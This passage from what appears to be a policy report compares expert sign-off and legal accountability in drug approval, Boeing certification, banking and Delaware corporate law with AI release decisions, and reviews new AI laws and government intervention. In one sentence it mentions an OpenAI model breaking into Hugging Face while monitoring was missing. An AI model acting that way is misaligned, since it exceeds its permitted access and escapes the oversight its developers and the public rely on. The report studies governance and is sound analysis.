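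The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 by another route, accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug before proving that it helps patients, if the drug improves a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The agency relied on evidence that aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It didn't treat its advisers' conclusion about the trials as grounds for refusal, and it approved the drug for a reason they hadn't voted on.

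Three committee members resigned within days, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. He had a personal reason to criticise the agency's use of advisers, but the study's counts come from public records that anyone can check.

In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling aducanumab. It said it was changing its priorities and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. Few patients had received the drug, partly because Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, covered it only for people in clinical trials. The withdrawal therefore doesn't prove that the advisers were right about the science.

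The FDA's advisory committee couldn't stop the approval, but its public vote gave doctors and insurers a reason to look at the evidence for themselves. The vote also meant that the FDA's decision damaged the agency's reputation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also only advises, but the public doesn't see its recommendations, so the chief executive risks much less by rejecting one.

Because FDA advisory committees vote in public, outsiders can also count how often the agency goes against their advice. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that the agency approved a product after a negative vote only six times between 2017 and 2022. Nobody outside OpenAI could count how often the company has released a model against its experts' advice.

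### Boeing employees who approve Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. These employees act for the government when they approve a design or witness a test, although the manufacturer pays and promotes them. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role during the certification of the 737 MAX. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

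Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

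Boeing surveyed its representatives that month, and more than 520 replied. Of these, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing's chief executive later told Congress that 97% understood how to report such pressure. The two results are compatible, because people who know how to report pressure may still be afraid to do it.

The representatives also failed to pass important evidence to the FAA. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew this over a period of years, but none reported it because no rule specifically required them to. A licensed engineer's duty to notify the authorities addresses this kind of gap.

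The representatives had more independence under an earlier arrangement, in which the FAA appointed individual engineers. These engineers dealt regularly with FAA staff and feared losing their livelihoods if they made decisions the agency wouldn't have made. From 2009, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives, and its managers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's specialists. The FAA saved time because it received fewer enquiries, but it also received fewer warnings.

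Working for the government didn't fully protect experts from the same pressure. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In a survey of FAA safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of staff across the wider safety organisation replied, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Moving AI evaluators from a company to a government agency could leave them with a similar problem if the agency's managers want to please the company.

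Taking a concern to the top of the company didn't guarantee a hearing either. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, had warned his superiors about exhausted workers and rushed production. In February 2019 he wrote to every member of Boeing's board. None of them replied, and the second crash happened less than three weeks later. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems he described had caused either accident, but the directors couldn't have known that when they ignored him.

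### What changed at Boeing

Congress strengthened the FAA's control over the representatives in 2020. In 2021 Boeing separated their administration from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the representatives a neutral adviser they could go to with concerns about their work.

The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) examined these reforms through more than 250 interviews. It found that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still punish a representative through pay or the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some engineers officially had a new supervisor but still reported to the old one. A company supervisor who influenced an engineer's salary and career could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

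Boeing gave the panel no figures showing whether the reforms worked. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus awards for 2022, so executives had little financial reason to welcome reports of safety problems from the representatives below them.

FAA employees described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting either. Senator Cantwell said that interference was still occurring (Office of Senator Cantwell, 2024). The agency accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

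### Did strong risk officers protect banks?

Campos and colleagues want AI developers to have a chief risk officer who challenges managers without making their decisions. Many banks already have one, and researchers have used the financial crisis of 2007–2009 to compare banks that had strong risk officers with banks that had weak ones.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at US bank holding companies. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included someone with financial experience. Pay is relevant to independence because it indicates how much status the officer has when arguing with the head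 of a profitable trading desk.

Companies with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and share returns, and less exposure to rare, very large losses (tail risk). From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk and better returns on assets the next year.

This doesn't prove that the risk officers caused the better results, because cautious banks may be more likely to hire strong ones. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and lose 2% of their loans in a crisis, while the other half are bold and lose 6%. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones have strong risk officers, banks with strong officers lose 2.8% on average and the others 5.2%. The officers appear to have cut losses almost in half, even if they had no effect.

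Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this problem in a 2010 version of the study, which used data on the 74 largest listed companies. They compared each company with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences such as a long tradition of caution. They also allowed for the possibility that past risk had influenced a company's choice of controls. The link remained after both adjustments. But if a new chief executive both reduced lending and promoted the risk officer, the officer could still look more effective than they were.

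A change in the law provided a better test. After the crisis, Congress required banks above a certain size to have a risk committee on the board, and the largest banks to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a 2019 working paper, compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that didn't, and found that neither requirement reduced risk.

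The two results may be compatible. The law could make a bank create the post, but it couldn't make the chief executive listen to the person who held it. The index measured pay and status as well as whether the post existed. Alternatively, risk officers may never have had much effect, and cautious banks may have been safer for other reasons. Either way, an AI developer that appoints a chief risk officer gives the public little evidence that its releases are safer unless it also shows what the officer has changed.

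### What expert authority needs, and what AI developers have

The table compares these industries with AI developers on five conditions. The fifth condition comes mainly from the contrast between a Qualified Person's signature and an FDA committee's vote.

| Condition | In the other industries | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Clear for a batch of medicine, much less so for a new drug | Each developer writes its own thresholds, and few of them put a number on acceptable risk |
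| Independent appointment | Manufacturers choose Qualified Persons, but the law sets their qualifications; Boeing appointed its own representatives | OpenAI's chief executive appoints its safety advisers; Anthropic's trust must approve that company's outside reviewers |
| Protection from dismissal or retaliation | FDA advisers mostly have careers elsewhere; Boeing could still affect its representatives' pay | Weak for staff; OpenAI's advisers serve one-year terms that the chief executive need not renew |
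| Access to the top | US rules have bank risk officers report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee; Boeing's managers stood between its representatives and the FAA | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides jointly with the chief executive; OpenAI's advisers report to its leadership |
| Legal force | Nobody may sell a batch that a Qualified Person hasn't certified | No equivalent rule for a new model |

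AI developers come closest to meeting the condition on access, though OpenAI's board may still have to ask for the advisers' reports. Boeing's experience suggests that access should come with a duty to respond. A board could require a written answer within a week to every formal safety objection, which would take little of the directors' time.

Protection is the condition a developer could improve most quickly on its own. OpenAI could give its safety advisers fixed terms of several years, and let only the board's safety committee remove them. An outside body could also review disputed dismissals, such as those of the three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026. Such a review would reassure other employees if the dismissal was justified and protect them if it was not.

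Independent experts also have limited influence if they have no power to decide. AI companies don't pay METR, so it is better protected from pressure than Boeing's representatives were. But its position is closer to that of an FDA adviser, and it gets less of the publicity that made the aducanumab vote matter.

Agreed standards will take longest, because researchers don't yet know how to measure several of the dangers. But a signatory could already confirm that monitoring was running during every test, that each required test had received its full time, and that the decision-makers had seen the testers' original report. These are factual questions, like what a tablet contains, and nobody needs to predict a catastrophe to answer them. Such a check would have caught the missing monitoring before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, provided the executives couldn't waive the sign-off to keep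 to their schedule.

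## Legal accountability for release decisions

No law requires an expert to sign off before a company releases an AI model, so the people who approve a release answer for it only afterwards, if at all. Whether a court can hold them accountable depends on what duty they owed, how badly they breached it, and who has the right to sue. In the United States, directors and executives owe these duties mainly under company law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, so Delaware's courts set the standard for most leading developers.

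### What Delaware expects of directors

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest, and they leave a decision alone unless a shareholder can show otherwise. Suppose the directors of an AI company read the testers' full report, hear the objections, and approve a model that they think has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster happens and shareholders sue, the directors would probably still win, because the court would review how they reached the decision rather than whether 2% was too high a risk.

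Directors also have a duty of oversight, which covers what they fail to look into. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company, in which the court said directors must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches them. As Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues explain in *Boeing* (2021), directors are liable only if they completely failed to set up reporting on the company's most critical risks, or set it up but failed to monitor it, for instance by consciously ignoring warnings.

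The courts treat this kind of failure as disloyalty. That makes it hard to prove, because a shareholder has to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their job, but it also removes a common defence. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) notes that a company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the duty in 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The court held that the company's compliance with food safety regulations didn't show that its directors had their own system for monitoring food safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). A board can't let managers choose what to report about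 a risk this central to the business. A board that heard about launches only when managers thought them important, as Toner says OpenAI's did in 2022, would be in a weak position under that rule.

### Boeing's directors in court twice

Boeing's shareholders have sued its directors over safety twice, and Judge Morgan Zurn ruled on both cases. The harm was far worse in the first case, but the more important legal difference was what the directors had done beforehand.

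The first case followed the 737 MAX crashes. Zurn (2021) let the claim against the directors go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. At that stage a judge assumes the shareholders' allegations are true. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. Weinstein and colleagues add that, after the first crash, management took a week to notify the directors and then told them the meeting was optional. Zurn inferred that the directors hadn't discussed safety at meetings whose minutes didn't mention it. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing, and the company agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors.

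In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had left out four bolts. Shareholders sued again, listing 95 pages of warnings the directors had received. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The directors had discussed safety at every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

Some of the warnings were serious. Employees kept certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and in 2023 management told the directors that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a continuing problem that managers were addressing, not a sign that the board had to step in. The shareholders also objected to the production schedule, but Zurn treated monthly targets as business decisions that deserve the presumption of good faith. The directors had seen staffing and quality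 flagged as risks to the schedule, and management had postponed some of its targets.

Courts would probably treat an AI company's launch date the same way. A board might hear every month that testers are still getting round a filter and that engineers are still improving it. If the board let the launch proceed and somebody later got round the filter to cause a disaster, the directors could rely on the 2026 ruling. Directors who had never asked about the filter could face a claim like the one in 2021, even though the harm would be identical.

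This gives directors a strong reason to demand information, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2022 and 2023, but only a weak reason to refuse a release. A cynical board could collect safety reports mainly to protect itself. Zurn answers that judges who treated every troubling report as proof of disloyalty would punish directors for setting up the reporting that the law requires. This argument is persuasive for routine reports, but less so for a formal recommendation against a release, which a board can't easily mistake for routine news.

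Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) says it restates long-standing law. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says it takes a narrower view of directors' liability than other recent cases.

### Who can sue, and how often they win

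Directors owe their fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. In the 2021 Boeing decision on the 737 MAX crashes, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn acknowledged that the main victims were the dead and their families, but the case was about the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors had lost. Someone injured in an attack that an AI model made possible would need a different kind of lawsuit. If a release harmed only people outside the company and the company still made money, the shareholders might have no loss to recover.

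Shareholders who sue directors for failing in their duty of oversight seldom win, even when the company has suffered. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware case on this duty and found that courts rarely impose liability, although the doctrine has changed how boards behave. The first full trial of such a claim ended in March 2026, more than a decade after the listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell ice cream that prompted it. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) considered a win for the directors highly probable, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders settled a similar case over users' data one day into the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025). The shareholders had sought $7 billion, and their lawyers put the settlement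 at $190 million in Scott+Scott's *Case Study*.

In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*. The court was ruling on a claim that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, had ignored sexual harassment at the company and taken part in it. An officer must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upward. At an AI company, this could oblige a head of safety to tell the board that nobody is monitoring the models in testing, even against the chief executive's wishes.

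But the claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue an officer. The court dismissed the claim against Fairhurst for this reason in March 2023, as Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023) describes, and it dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers for the same reason in 2021. A board that had approved a bad release would be unlikely to sue the chief executive who proposed it.

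OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and this status does more to protect a cautious board than to hold a reckless one accountable. Directors who delay a profitable model can cite their duty to weigh the company's public purpose. Only shareholders can enforce that duty, not the people a model might hurt, and in a listed company those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The court must also accept any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. OpenAI is a partial exception, because two attorneys general, who act for the public, have safety agreements with it.

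### Making one person answerable

Other laws hold individuals responsible more directly. John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodent contamination in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. The problem persisted the next year, and prosecutors charged Park personally. He said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended harm. Park's fine was only $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives over a salmonella outbreak.

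Under a rule like this, a chief executive who designated someone else to approve a release, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows, would still be responsible if the release were dangerous. But the rule works best when a statute clearly defines the offence. Inspectors can establish whether food is contaminated, but no US statute makes it a crime to release a model whose residual risk is too high, and there is no agreed threshold for that risk. Without a clear standard, executives who faced jail for any serious harm would have a reason to refuse nearly every release, as an expert with a veto might.

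Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, requires more proof of personal fault. A bank must tell its regulators in writing which senior manager is responsible for each important area, and the regulators must approve that person. If the bank breaks a rule, they can penalise the manager responsible for that area if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under a separate law, a senior manager who takes a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

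One case under the regime closely resembles a bad software release. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers had trouble using them. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier adequately, including checking that the supplier was ready. The regulator didn't need to show that he wanted a hasty launch or knew it would fail.

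Under such a regime, an AI company executive who approved a model after seeing a slide that read "below threshold" would have to explain what they had done to check it. The regime would also address Thompson's problem of many hands, because the company would have to decide who was responsible before anything went wrong. It would leave open whether that person should be a scientist or a manager. Abarca was a technical executive, and a company could give the responsibility to its head of safety. But naming a head of safety who couldn't stop a launch would only give the company someone to blame, so the law would need to ensure that the named person had the power to refuse a release.

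### What the new AI laws require

The laws written for frontier AI mostly regulate companies rather than individuals. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet their obligations.

| Law | What it requires of the largest developers | Maximum fine |
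|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code also divide up responsibility for them | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

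The American fines are small compared with the cost of delaying a release. If a two-month delay costs a company $3 billion in revenue, as in the earlier example, a $1 million fine equals about half an hour of that lost revenue. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion.

None of these laws specifies who must make the release decision, though the European code comes closest. A signatory can satisfy the code's rule on responsibility by assigning oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and making the executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and may not run research or product development. Someone else, such as an internal auditor, checks that the system works. This division is close to the one Campos and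 colleagues recommend, and it doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model. A company could meet this requirement by writing that the chief executive decides alone. In its published compliance framework, OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and its Irish company responsible for complying with the European code, but it names no individual for either.

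SB 53 could still change directors' exposure to liability under Delaware law. In the 2026 case, Zurn distinguished business risks, on which directors have wide discretion, from breaches of the law, on which they have none. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that SB 53 moves catastrophic AI risk closer to the second category, because developers now have a legal duty to manage it. The statute requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so directors who knowingly let a company skip a promised test would be letting it break the law. No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026), so this argument is still untested.

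The law also makes it safest for companies to promise procedures they can certainly follow and to stay vague about how much risk they will take. A developer that promised never to release a model with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would break the law by releasing one at 0.3%, but a developer that promised to keep the risk "acceptable", as OpenAI's framework does, could release the same model after judging 0.3% acceptable. A legislature could remove the incentive to be vague by setting the limit itself. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 partly did this by forbidding the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's later amendments removed that rule.

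SB 53's whistleblower protections may affect release decisions more than its fines do. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. A warning like the one two OpenAI employees emailed to executives in 2026 would then reach the board even if the executives dismissed it, and directors would find it much harder to claim later that nobody had told them. An engineer in another department who noticed the same danger might not be protected, however.

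### When the government makes the decision

In June 2026 the US government began taking part in release decisions. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic couldn't restore them until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

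The export-control order came after Anthropic had released the models, and it overrode the executives' decision for 19 days. Early access is a milder intervention, because the company can still launch a model if officials object. But a company that has just seen a rival temporarily lose its best products is unlikely to treat a request from the same government as optional.

Officials have a better claim than executives to accept risks for the public, since they answer to an elected president and to Congress. That claim depends on the public being able to see what they decided and why. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the administration applies the same standard to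 every developer, or whether it considers anything besides a model's danger.

Government access could also make executives less accountable. After a disaster, a chief executive could say that officials had studied the model for 30 days and raised no objection, and the officials could reply that the framework was voluntary and the company had made the decision. The government could prevent this by recording what its testers saw and recommended, and by stating that its silence isn't approval.

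The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) leaves release decisions to companies and investigates afterwards. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Testimony could add to the public record, because companies have not named the person who made the decision for most of the releases between 2024 and 2026. Executives would find it harder to attribute a decision to "the company" when investigators question them.

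The FTC is relying on its power over deceptive and unfair business practices. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about how safe a model is, so a company that promises little faces little risk of a deception case. Under the broader unfairness test, the commission considers whether a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If it applied that test to a release, the commissioners would weigh benefit against harm much as the executive who approved it would have, but with evidence of what the model did after release.
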